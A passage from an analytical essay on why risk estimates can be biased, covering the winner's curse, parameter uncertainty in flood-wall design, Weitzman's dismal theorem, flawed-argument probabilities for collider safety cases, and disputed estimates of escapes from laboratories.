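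The gap between predicted and actual cost can be large in problems of realistic size. *Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem* (2022) compares several ways of scheduling surgery. With the method that only minimised average cost in the sample, schedules in the worst cases cost more than twice what was predicted. More cautious methods had much smaller gaps.

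If a model's errors are purely random, an analyst can avoid the winner's curse by choosing a policy on one half of the data and evaluating it on the other. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this safeguard can fail when the model has the wrong form or, like most machine-learning models, shrinks its predictions towards zero where data are scarce. They designed a simulation of matching refugees to cities where they might find work, in which no policy could beat random placement, but a standard evaluation still reported employment gains of around 60 per cent.

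They also found 55 papers on such policies in *Management Science* over the past decade, and all but two used a model to judge the policy. This doesn't prove that the reported gains were false, but the simulation shows that a large gain predicted this way is weak evidence of a real one. After Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to two teams working on refugee placement, one team developed estimates that don't rely on such a model, to establish its gains rigorously.

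### Treating fitted numbers as known

An analyst can go wrong even without comparing projects. Suppose a town wants a flood wall that the river will top in only 1 per cent of years. In the town's ten years of records, the river's annual peak averaged 3 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If annual peaks follow a normal distribution, 1 per cent of them will be more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so the engineer builds the wall 4.16 metres high.

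She has treated the mean and standard deviation of ten observations as if they were the river's true values. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure Probability Under Parameter Uncertainty*, calculate how this affects the probability of failure. Their main example is an insurer deciding how much capital to hold, and they also mention flood defences. They imagine many firms that follow the same procedure, each with its own short record, and ask what fraction will fail.

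For the wall, the calculation goes as follows. Let n be the number of years on record and z the number of standard deviations the engineer adds, here 2.33. Next year's peak differs from the sample mean for two reasons, the river's own variation and the error in the mean, so the difference has a variance of (1 + 1/n) times the true variance. The engineer also had to estimate the standard deviation, which turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, a similar bell curve with fatter tails. The true chance that the river tops the wall is therefore

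P(T > z / √(1 + 1/n)),

where T follows that Student-t distribution. With ten years of data, this is the chance that T exceeds 2.22, which is 2.7 per cent.

| Years of data | True chance when the target is 1% | True chance when the target is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.36% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.14% |

Gerrard and Tsanakas report slightly higher figures for ten observations, 3.2 and 1.0 per cent, because they divide by n instead of n − 1 when they estimate the variance.

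The error is larger when the record is shorter and the event is rarer. With ten years of data, a target chance of 20 per cent becomes an actual chance of 22 per cent, which hardly matters. A target of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 320, roughly thirty times as high. Rules for the Dutch coast set targets between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000, so engineers there have to extrapolate far beyond the floods they have measured.

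Errors in the wall's height don't cancel out, because building it too low adds more risk than building it too high by the same amount removes. Suppose the river's true values match those in the records, so 4.16 metres is the right height. A wall 25 centimetres lower has a 3.4 per cent chance of flooding each year, and one 25 centimetres higher has about a 0.24 per cent chance. If half the towns make the first mistake and half make the second, the walls are the right height on average, but the average risk is 1.8 per cent a year.

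The engineer can avoid this by using a *predictive probability*, which averages over the parameter values that fit her data. She would then build to 4.48 metres, and towns that followed her method would flood 1 per cent of the time. Gerrard and Tsanakas prove that this kind of adjustment works for a wide class of distributions. But they assume that the analyst knows which family the distribution belongs to and that the process doesn't change over time. A river whose floods are getting worse would violate the second assumption.

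Fat-tailed losses don't always make the problem worse. Insurers often model moderate losses with the exponential distribution and very large ones with the fat-tailed Pareto distribution. With ten observations, a 1 per cent target becomes 2.3 per cent for the one-parameter versions of both. The results match because a Pareto variable is an exponential one on a stretched scale. The number of parameters and the method of fitting them matter more. For the Weibull distribution, another common model of losses, a 0.1 per cent target with ten observations becomes 3.2 per cent under the usual maximum-likelihood method but 1.3 per cent under an alternative.

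The optimism also depends on the engineer setting the wall's height by her estimate, because towns with misleadingly calm records then build low walls. If a wall already stands and its true chance of failure is 0.1 per cent, estimates of that chance can be too high on average. An analyst who underestimates the standard deviation by a quarter will report about 0.002 per cent, and one who overestimates it by a quarter will report about 0.7 per cent. The average of the two is more than three times the true chance.

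### Short records of heavy-tailed losses

The Pareto distribution also shows how an accurate record of losses can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a town suffers one loss a year, of at least $1 million, and the chance that the loss exceeds x million dollars is x^(−1.1). The mean loss is 1.1/0.1, or $11 million. But about 93 per cent of losses, 1 − 11^(−1.1), are below the mean, and half are under $1.9 million.

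About one loss in 2,000 exceeds $1 billion, but losses of that size account for half of the mean. The town has a 95 per cent chance of going a century without one. Across such centuries, the recorded losses average about $5.5 million a year, half the true mean.

Averaged over all centuries, the sample mean is still $11 million, because it is far too high in the rare centuries with a gigantic loss. It is therefore unbiased in the strict sense, but too low for nearly everyone who calculates it. If the exponent were 1 or less, the true mean would be infinite, and every finite record would underestimate it.

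### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that ignorance of a parameter could produce an equally extreme result from a distribution that looks harmless. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he asks how much people would give up today to guarantee one extra unit of consumption about two centuries from now. Consumption at that time, C, measured as a multiple of today's, is uncertain, and its logarithm follows a normal distribution. The answer depends on the average of C^(−η), where C^(−η) is the value of an extra unit to people who consume C, and η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman suggests 2 as a plausible value for η, which means that halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.

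If log consumption is normally distributed and people know its spread, the average of C^(−η) is finite. If they have to learn the spread from a limited number of observations, log consumption follows a Student-t distribution, as with the flood wall. Under a standard prior that favours no scale over any other, the average of C^(−η) is then infinite, however many observations they have.

This happens because harm can grow faster than its probability shrinks. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption is 100 times more valuable in a future where consumption has fallen by 99.9 per cent than in one where it has fallen by 99 per cent. Under a normal distribution for log consumption with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability density of the worse future is about 570,000 times lower, so it adds very little to the average. Under a fat tail that falls with the tenth power of log consumption,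 the density is only about 58 times lower, so the worse future adds more than the milder one. Even worse futures add more still, so the average has no finite value.

Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally, so he put a floor under consumption. He tied its level to how much people would pay to lower the chance of civilisation ending, by analogy with what they pay to lower their own risk of death. If that value is 100 times a year's consumption per person, the floor is 1 per cent of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is 0.1 per cent. His dismal theorem states that for any fixed amount of data, the price of the guaranteed future unit grows without limit as this value does, although for any fixed value the price approaches its true level as data accumulate. A cost-benefit analysis can therefore depend heavily on how bad the worst case is, which nobody knows well.

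He applied the idea to warming and guessed a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C in about two centuries. He called these figures extremely crude.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, doubts that the theorem applies. He points out that it holds only if the tail is fat relative to people's aversion to risk and an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. He finds the second condition unrealistic because it implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance that it would hit. He also argues that data from an Antarctic ice core put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which would rule out an infinite result.

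To measure how fat the tail is, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated a Pareto exponent of about 4.2 for declines of more than 15 per cent, and 2.4 for declines of more than 70 per cent. Taking 3 as a representative value, he concluded that the theorem would need a risk aversion of at least 4. That threshold seems too high, because his condition concerns the probability density of consumption, while his estimates describe the cumulative probability of a fall. Correcting for this lowers it to 3. Weitzman's value of 2 is still below that, but the 2.4 for the worst disasters has a margin of error of 0.75, so the threshold for those could be below 2. These were also national collapses, in countries that could still trade with others and receive aid, which would be impossible if the whole planet were ruined.

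Nordhaus's objection about policy is harder to answer. The theorem doesn't include a choice of policy, and an unbounded expected loss doesn't help anyone choose between policies if they all leave the worst outcomes equally likely. If no one can stop the largest asteroids, they don't affect how much we should spend on stopping smaller ones.

Weitzman had already answered earlier criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), where he says that he cares more about the basic ideas than the particular mathematics. Even if better statistics cut his 5 per cent chance of extreme warming to 2 per cent, he would still find that risk disturbing. He adds that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own climate models, so Nordhaus's objection to it implies that those models' results are fragile too. In the original paper, Weitzman had argued that a bound on temperature or utility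 merely replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the bound.

Weitzman's general point holds up better than his conclusion that expected harm is infinite. Treating an uncertain spread of outcomes as known understates the chance of extreme ones, and this can change the answer when the worst losses have no limit. But uncertainty about the spread raises the chance of extremely good outcomes as much as extremely bad ones, and expected harm becomes infinite only because people are averse to risk.

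### Which errors grow with ignorance

Errors from fitting parameters to limited data give the strongest support to the idea that estimates become more optimistic as understanding shrinks, at least when people design to a target level of risk. The true risk exceeds the target by more as data get scarcer and the event gets rarer, even when there are no competing projects to choose from and the model omits no possibilities. The optimizer's curse supports the idea only for options that someone selected because they looked good, but among those the bias is largest for the poorly understood ones. An analyst who has a sound prior and averages over her uncertainty avoids both effects, so they don't establish Quiggin's claim about every formal model.

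A reassuring record of heavy-tailed losses misleads only people who use a point estimate, such as the typical loss or the average of a short record, as their forecast. An analyst who knows the Pareto distribution in the example will expect losses of $11 million a year whether or not the town has ever had a large one, and the tail of her distribution will include billion-dollar losses. But if she has to estimate the exponent from the same short record and treats her estimate as known, she will repeat the engineer's mistake.

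## Very small probabilities and the chance that the argument is wrong

The engineer who built a flood wall from ten years of records knew which family of distributions her river followed, but not its parameters. If she had chosen the wrong family or made an arithmetic mistake, even her more careful wall might have failed far more often than she promised, and she could not have seen this from the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that such errors matter most when the stated risk is tiny. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to accept the risk also has to allow for the possibility that the argument is wrong.

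Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed.

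Suppose 1,000 reports each claim a risk of one in a billion. The claim is correct in 999 of them, and in the other the true risk is 1 in 1,000. A critic who checked a report at random would almost certainly find nothing wrong with it. But the average risk across all 1,000 is about one in a million, so as a group the reports are far too optimistic.

The formula also applies to claims that something is impossible, where P(X given A) is zero. It applies, too, to the paper that proposed it, which Ord and colleagues published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010. They suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take such reports at face value. The remaining 10 per cent chance that the risk is one in a million still raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

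### How arguments fail

An argument is sound, in this sense, if its background theory and its model are both adequate and its calculations are correct. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics will do for most asteroids but not for the electrons in an atom. Ord and colleagues treat slips in calculation as independent of the other failures, which gives

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given theory) × P(calculation correct).

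If the theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the whole argument has about a 2 per cent chance of failing. Risk analysts more often divide uncertainty into uncertainty about the model and uncertainty about its parameters, which leaves out wrong theories and arithmetic mistakes.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is an example of theory failure. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat inside it. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

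The standard example of model failure is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers were leading physicists with strong reasons to get the yield right. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, their best guess was 6 megatons, within a range of 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, where it killed one of the crew.

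Bravo was the first of six tests in its series, and the other five included both overshoots and shortfalls. The designers originally expected about 4 megatons from Romeo, which yielded 11. They expected about 1 megaton from Koon, which yielded only 110 kilotons, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Koon fell short by a larger factor than Bravo overshot. Bravo is the famous one because a bomb that is too large does more harm than one that is too small, so a collection of famous errors will make prediction errors look more one-sided than they are.

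Nobody has measured how often risk assessments contain serious mistakes, so Ord and colleagues use error rates from other fields. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Hospital staff get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Johnson (2017) uses such figures to suggest a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of error in the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator near Geneva.

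These rates are easy to misuse because most of the errors in the journal sample came from rounding and transcription, and few of those would overturn a conclusion. An analyst can say that 10 per cent of arguments contain some error and that 1 in 100,000 of those cases ends in disaster, or that 1 in 1,000 contains a serious error and that 1 in 1,000 of those cases ends in disaster. Both give an added risk of one in a million. But if she multiplies the 10 per cent error rate from the first description by the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster from the second, she gets 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high.

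### Which way doubt moves an estimate

Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, doubt about an argument makes the risk more uncertain without making it larger, since the true risk might be lower than estimated. But they reply that an estimate of one in a billion could fall only slightly, and practically any other figure would be higher.

The formula shows exactly when this reply works. Let r be the reported probability, f the chance that the argument fails, and s the probability of the event if it does. Then

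P(X) − r = f × (s − r).

Doubt about the argument raises the estimate if s is greater than r and lowers it if s is smaller. The table shows how far a 1 in 10 chance that the argument is wrong can move different estimates if s could be anything from 0 to 1.

| Reported probability | Lowest value after allowing for failure | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.9 in a billion | 10 per cent |
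| 1 per cent | 0.9 per cent | 10.9 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 45 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 89.1 per cent | 99.1 per cent |

The first estimate can fall by a tenth or rise a hundred-million-fold. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that allowing for error lowers very high estimates. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning above 999,999,999 in a billion. Someone who knew nothing else about the election should be much less confident than that, because the chance that the model is wrong is far greater than the chance of the incumbent losing if the model is right.

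For probabilities in the middle of the range, the formula can therefore move an estimate up or down. An analyst might report a 30 per cent chance that a dam will run over budget. Doubt about her analysis should raise that figure if most similar dams run over budget, and lower it if few do. The same is true of any estimate of this size, including many of those for catastrophe from AI.

So this is an argument against extreme estimates. It suggests that risk estimates are too optimistic only because safety reports tend to put the probability of disaster near zero. For the same reason, a report that gave a one in a billion chance of discovering a cure would probably be too pessimistic. One that called a disaster practically certain would probably exaggerate the danger. Quiggin's hypothesis is much broader, since it covers estimates of any size.

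Not every tiny probability is suspect. Ord and colleagues note that running a lottery requires reliable probabilities below one in a million. Those probabilities rest on a simple argument that thousands of draws have tested. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil, since any argument that it is safe could be wrong. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. A new physics experiment is different if somebody has described a way that running it, but not calling it off, could cause a disaster.

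### The strangelet bound

In 1999 the Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would create *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter made from three kinds of quark instead of the usual two. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth.

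Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for natural collisions that would already have caused such a disaster if it were possible. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have struck the Moon with enough energy for billions of years. But anything they create there flies off at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up before it stopped. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest. The physicists therefore considered the rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in open space. Slow strangelets from these would drift into the gas that forms new stars, and each contaminated star would eventually explode like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues used this rate to calculate that the chance of making a dangerous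 strangelet was below 1 in 10^19 per collision, which put the annual risk below 2 in a billion for 2 × 10^10 collisions a year.

They chose unfavourable assumptions throughout, such as that only the heaviest nuclei could make strangelets. Ord and colleagues object that the argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the bound. Conservative assumptions help if a quantity in the model turns out worse than expected, but not if the model has the wrong structure.

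*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues), the safety review for Brookhaven, soon described a way the bound could fail. A strangelet might survive for more than a ten-millionth of a second and then decay. One made in space would decay long before it reached a star, but one made in the laboratory could last long enough to do damage, so the supernova record would not be evidence that the collider is safe. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent 2000) identified several more loopholes.

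But neither Kent nor Jaffe and colleagues thought that these loopholes made a disaster likely. Strange matter would still have to be stable in bulk, last long enough in tiny lumps, carry a negative charge, and form in a collision so hot that it should tear such lumps apart. Jaffe and colleagues considered each of these unlikely. If their reasons justify putting the chance of all four at one in a million, a 0.3 per cent chance that the astronomical argument fails adds only 3 in a billion to the risk, about as much as the original bound. The number of weak steps in an argument is therefore a poor guide to the danger without an estimate of how likely the disaster would be if that argument were set aside. Kent warns, however, that the theoretical and astronomical arguments are not independent. A surprise in quark physics could undermine both.

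Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, focused on what the physicists said about their results. Dar and colleagues had concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. But if the risk were at their upper limit, the collider would have about a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth in that time. Over the planned ten years, the limit was 2 in 100 million, or 120 expected deaths in a population of six billion. Kent thought nobody would have authorised an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

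Jaffe and colleagues had made a similar mistake in the first version of their review. On one set of conservative assumptions, they reasoned that if the collider were likely to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon and destroyed it. The Moon's survival does rule out a likely disaster, but it is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. At that level of risk, the Moon would have met about one dangerous strangelet on average, and would have had a 37 per cent chance of meeting none. The first version had described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent's criticism, the physicists withdrew that description and refined the calculation. Their weakest limit became 1 in 100,000, which corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths.

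Kent stressed that a limit is not an estimate. The true risk may well have been zero, and then even the smallest of these numbers was too high. The physicists were too optimistic to treat the limits as reassuring and to ignore the chance that the reasoning behind them was wrong. Kent, their critic, also made a mistake, which he found in 2015 after a query from Johnson. His published article had doubled the largest of the review's risk limits, which made the collider look more dangerous.

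### Disasters that leave no observers

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a different flaw in arguments from survival. Suppose some natural process destroys 99 out of every 100 inhabited planets before anyone there takes up astronomy. Every astronomer would still find that her own planet had survived, so she couldn't conclude from its survival that such disasters are rare. This is an *observer-selection effect*, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

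The selection effect weakens arguments about strangelets less than it might seem, because the destruction of Mars or a distant star need not have killed us, so their survival is still evidence. It is a more serious problem for arguments about *vacuum decay*, in which a violent collision tips empty space into a lower energy state and the change spreads outwards at the speed of light. Nobody could see it coming or survive to observe it afterwards. Jaffe and colleagues had compared the collider's planned 2 × 10^11 collisions with about 10^47 natural ones in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and put the chance of vacuum decay below 2 in 10^36. That calculation uses our survival as evidence, which the selection effect makes invalid.

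Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a replacement based on the age of the Earth. If disasters regularly sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the disasters had time to strike. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They inferred that such natural disasters strike a habitable planet at most about once in a billion years. Natural collisions should trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators, so the annual risk from accelerators would be below 1 in 10^12.

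By then the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years. Ord and colleagues correctly cite this as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. But a flaw in a safety argument does not show that the argument understated the risk, and the new limit is 2,000 times lower than the one Dar and colleagues had calculated for strangelets. For vacuum decay, however, the figure rose from 2 in 10^36 over the life of the machine to 1 in 10^12 a year, and most of the earlier figure's apparent precision was unjustified.

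Kent soon objected to the replacement in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, arguing that the Earth's late formation is usually no evidence that disasters are rare. Suppose disasters strike planets at a steady rate, but only once the planets exist. A planet that formed early and one that formed late then have the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years, as the Earth has, so disasters should not make observers on late-forming planets any rarer relative to those on early ones. The inference works only if the disaster would also have ruined the region before the planet formed. Vacuum decay seems to meet this condition, but strangelets and black holes probably do not. Kent adds that, on cautious assumptions, the work of Jaffe and colleagues supports a factor of only 10 between natural and artificial disasters, where Tegmark and Bostrom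 used 1,000. That correction alone would raise their limit to 1 in 10^10.

### Several arguments in layers

Johnson traces how the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider changed in response to fears that it would create black holes. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, if space has hidden extra dimensions. A 2003 CERN report said that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, the process by which theory predicts that black holes lose energy. A pioneer of research on black-hole evaporation questioned that theory the following year, and CERN commissioned new work.

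The physicists kept the same conclusion while their reasons for it changed, which Johnson thinks could be a sign that they were reasoning towards a desired result. He quotes John Ellis, a CERN theorist who worked on the safety reviews, as calling the reviews "a foregone conclusion". But the same pattern would also appear if the physicists had relied from the start on a single good argument. Ellis said that the question always came back to cosmic rays. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) relies largely on the fact that cosmic rays have long produced collisions more energetic than the collider's.

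Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, the analysis that CERN then relied on, avoid basing their case on a single theory. They first argue that microscopic black holes decay almost instantly, on grounds that don't depend on the details of Hawking's derivation. They then consider what would happen if this were wrong. Most such black holes would start with an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived. To be dangerous, the black holes would have to lose their charge without decaying, but the physics that would remove the charge closely resembles the physics that would make them decay.

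Finally, Giddings and Mangano suppose that stable, neutral black holes exist anyway. How fast one grows depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the solar system has left. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs (the dense remains of dead stars) that astronomers know to be more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every possible distance falls into at least one. They assume the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

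If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. Shared assumptions usually make such a figure too low, because a single flaw with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining all three would raise the joint risk to at least 1 in 1,000. In this case, some of the dependence seems to make joint failure less likely. If black holes fail to decay because physicists have misunderstood quantum theory, that misunderstanding is also a reason to doubt that they would lose their charge, and according to the second argument, charged black holes are harmless.

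Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it settled the matter. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance of killing 6.5 billion people would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody should assume so low a figure without an argument. Most physicists would presumably call 0.15 per cent absurdly high, but it is hard to explain why without citing cosmic rays, and the figure applies only if the cosmic-ray argument is flawed. Physicists could still have a more general confidence that new accelerators don't produce objects that destroy the planet, which is reasonable but difficult to express as a number.

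The collider's uneventful operation since then is little evidence that it is safe. Johnson notes that in the scenario with a single extra dimension, a black hole might need 300,000 years to consume the Earth. The safety case also doesn't automatically cover later machines. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, had to repeat the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy.

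Johnson also reports that Mangano once mentioned in a talk a probability below 1 in 10^40 that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the laws of physics allowed dangerous black holes. This figure measures how strong the evidence is if the astrophysics is right, but doesn't include the chance that the astrophysics is wrong. An ordinary engineering failure at the collider gives some idea of how large that chance might be. One of the magnet units exploded during a test in 2007 because its designers and four engineering reviews had overlooked a simple balance of forces.

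### Escapes from laboratories

Analysts have records of accidents at laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, but their risk estimates still differ enormously. The US Department of Homeland Security planned a National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas cattle country, partly to study foot-and-mouth disease, and published a risk assessment in 2010. In *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment*, the National Research Council (2010) combined the department's figures and found a nearly 70 per cent chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection outside the facility during its 50-year life, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. That probability is equivalent to about 2.4 per cent a year.

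The department revised its design and analysis, and in 2012 it put the chance of an escape at 0.11 per cent over 50 years, or roughly 1 in 45,000 a year, about a thousandth of the earlier figure. Better engineering accounted for some of the fall. But in a second review that year, the National Research Council found that the new assessment used unsupported and overly optimistic rates of human error, and handled the dependence between failures badly. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the revised analysis was wrong and the earlier figure was right, the chance of an escape over 50 years would be about 7 per cent, more than 60 times the department's estimate.

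There was a similar gap in estimates of the risk from experiments that make bird flu spread more easily between mammals. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby (2014) used the accident record of American high-containment laboratories to estimate about 2 staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years. Published models of influenza gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a risk between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 1,000 that a laboratory will cause a pandemic in a given year.

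Ron Fouchier, who had led such experiments in Rotterdam, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that these figures ignored the precautions at his laboratory, such as vaccinating the staff. He calculated that, with these precautions, an accident there would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate is at least three million times lower than the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range.

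Most of the gap comes from the choice of evidence. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed the laboratory was typical of a group with a known record. Fouchier described it in detail and lowered his estimate for each safeguard. His approach can use information that theirs leaves out, and their figure may well be too pessimistic for an unusually careful laboratory. But multiplying many reductions together works only if the safeguards fail independently and none is counted twice. A worker who hides an accident to protect her job could defeat several safeguards at once. A record of a few thousand laboratory-years can support an infection rate of 2 in 1,000, but it is far too short to confirm a rate of one pandemic in 33 billion years.

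Like CERN's physicists, Fouchier was assessing his own laboratory's work. Suppose his calculation had a 1 per cent chance of being seriously wrong, and that in that case the risk was 1 in 10,000 a year, the lowest figure in his critics' range. The overall risk would then be about 1 in a million a year, which is a hundredth of his critics' lowest figure but about 33,000 times his own.

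## The view that errors run both ways or towards pessimism

Doubt about an argument raises a risk estimate of one in a billion, but it can raise or lower an estimate of 30 per cent. Critics of the incompleteness hypothesis think that analysts' errors in general have no fixed direction, or that they mostly exaggerate danger. Some argue from the logic of probability. Others point to regulators who deliberately choose cautious assumptions, and to warnings of harm that did not occur.

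### A bias that the reasoner knows about

Suppose the council puts the yearly chance of an explosion at the warehouse at 10 in 10,000, and is about to have the tanks inspected. It thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors will find corrosion, which would raise its estimate to 55 in 10,000. Finding none would lower the estimate to 5 in 10,000. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.1 × 55 + 0.9 × 5 = 10 in 10,000, the same as the council's current estimate.

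The same holds for anyone whose probabilities are consistent. If X is the unknown quantity and s is whatever she is about to learn, then

E[E(X given s)] = Σₛ P(s) Σₓ x P(x given s) = Σₓ x P(x) = E(X),

because adding up P(s) × P(x given s) over everything she might learn gives P(x). If the council expected the inspection to raise its estimate to 20 on average, it should be using 20 already. Similarly, an analyst who believes that estimates like hers usually come to half the true risk should double hers. Once she has done so, she has no reason to expect an error in one direction. She can accept the incompleteness hypothesis about other people's estimates, or about a calculation she hasn't finished adjusting, but not about her own final figure.

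This result is about averages. The council's estimate will probably fall, because nine in ten inspections find nothing. A historian who collected only the large upward revisions would wrongly conclude that the council was biased.

However, a council can follow the rules of probability perfectly and still be far too optimistic. If councils expect corrosion at only one in ten such warehouses but inspectors find it at half, the average estimate after inspection will be 30 in 10,000.

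Grant and Quiggin instead reply that the sums in the proof include only possibilities the reasoner has listed. The decision-maker in their model values her project at 8, while an observer who knows about the severe damage values it at −11. Nothing on her list would lead her to expect her valuation to fall. When she discovers the damage, she adds new rows to her table, but the proof covers only changes in the weights of existing rows.

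Their reply shows that a consistent reasoner can still be biased without knowing it, but it doesn't show in which direction. A Bayesian can also answer that she doesn't need to list a possibility to allow for it. If a hundred past estimates of similar projects averaged half the eventual loss, she can double her own without knowing what the earlier analysts missed. Quiggin's claim about every formal model doesn't seem to apply to a model that includes such a correction, provided the record is a good guide. Without such a record, she has nothing to base the correction on.

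### Caution on purpose

Analysts deliberately set many official risk estimates high. Nichols and Zeckhauser, two policy scholars at Harvard, described the practice in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had just issued guidelines that asked for a "plausible upper bound" on the cancer risk from a chemical, meaning a figure that the true risk almost certainly does not exceed. The plausible lower bound was usually zero. Officials deciding on a rule seldom saw the range or the most likely value.

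The upper bound was the product of a long series of choices. The table gives some of those that Nichols and Zeckhauser criticised.

| Step | Cautious assumption | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions | A new dye stays in use for 40 years | The real average is under a third of that |
| Exposure | Every plant has weather as bad for pollution as Pittsburgh's | Over 50 per cent too high on average, according to industry critics |
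| Fitting the data | Use the upper 95 per cent limit instead of the best fit | Usually two or three times higher |
| Animals to humans | Scale doses by body surface instead of weight | About 13 times higher from mice, 6 times from rats |
| High doses to low | Risk stays proportional to dose, however small | Often hundreds or thousands of times higher than in rival models |

The last three rows compare one assumption with another. They show that the agency usually chose the higher figure, but not that this figure was wrong, because nobody knew the true risks. Decision analysts assessing perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, tried two options for each of three such factors and got answers that differed 35,000-fold. Standard procedure would have selected the highest, though Nichols and Zeckhauser concede that scientists could not tell which was best.

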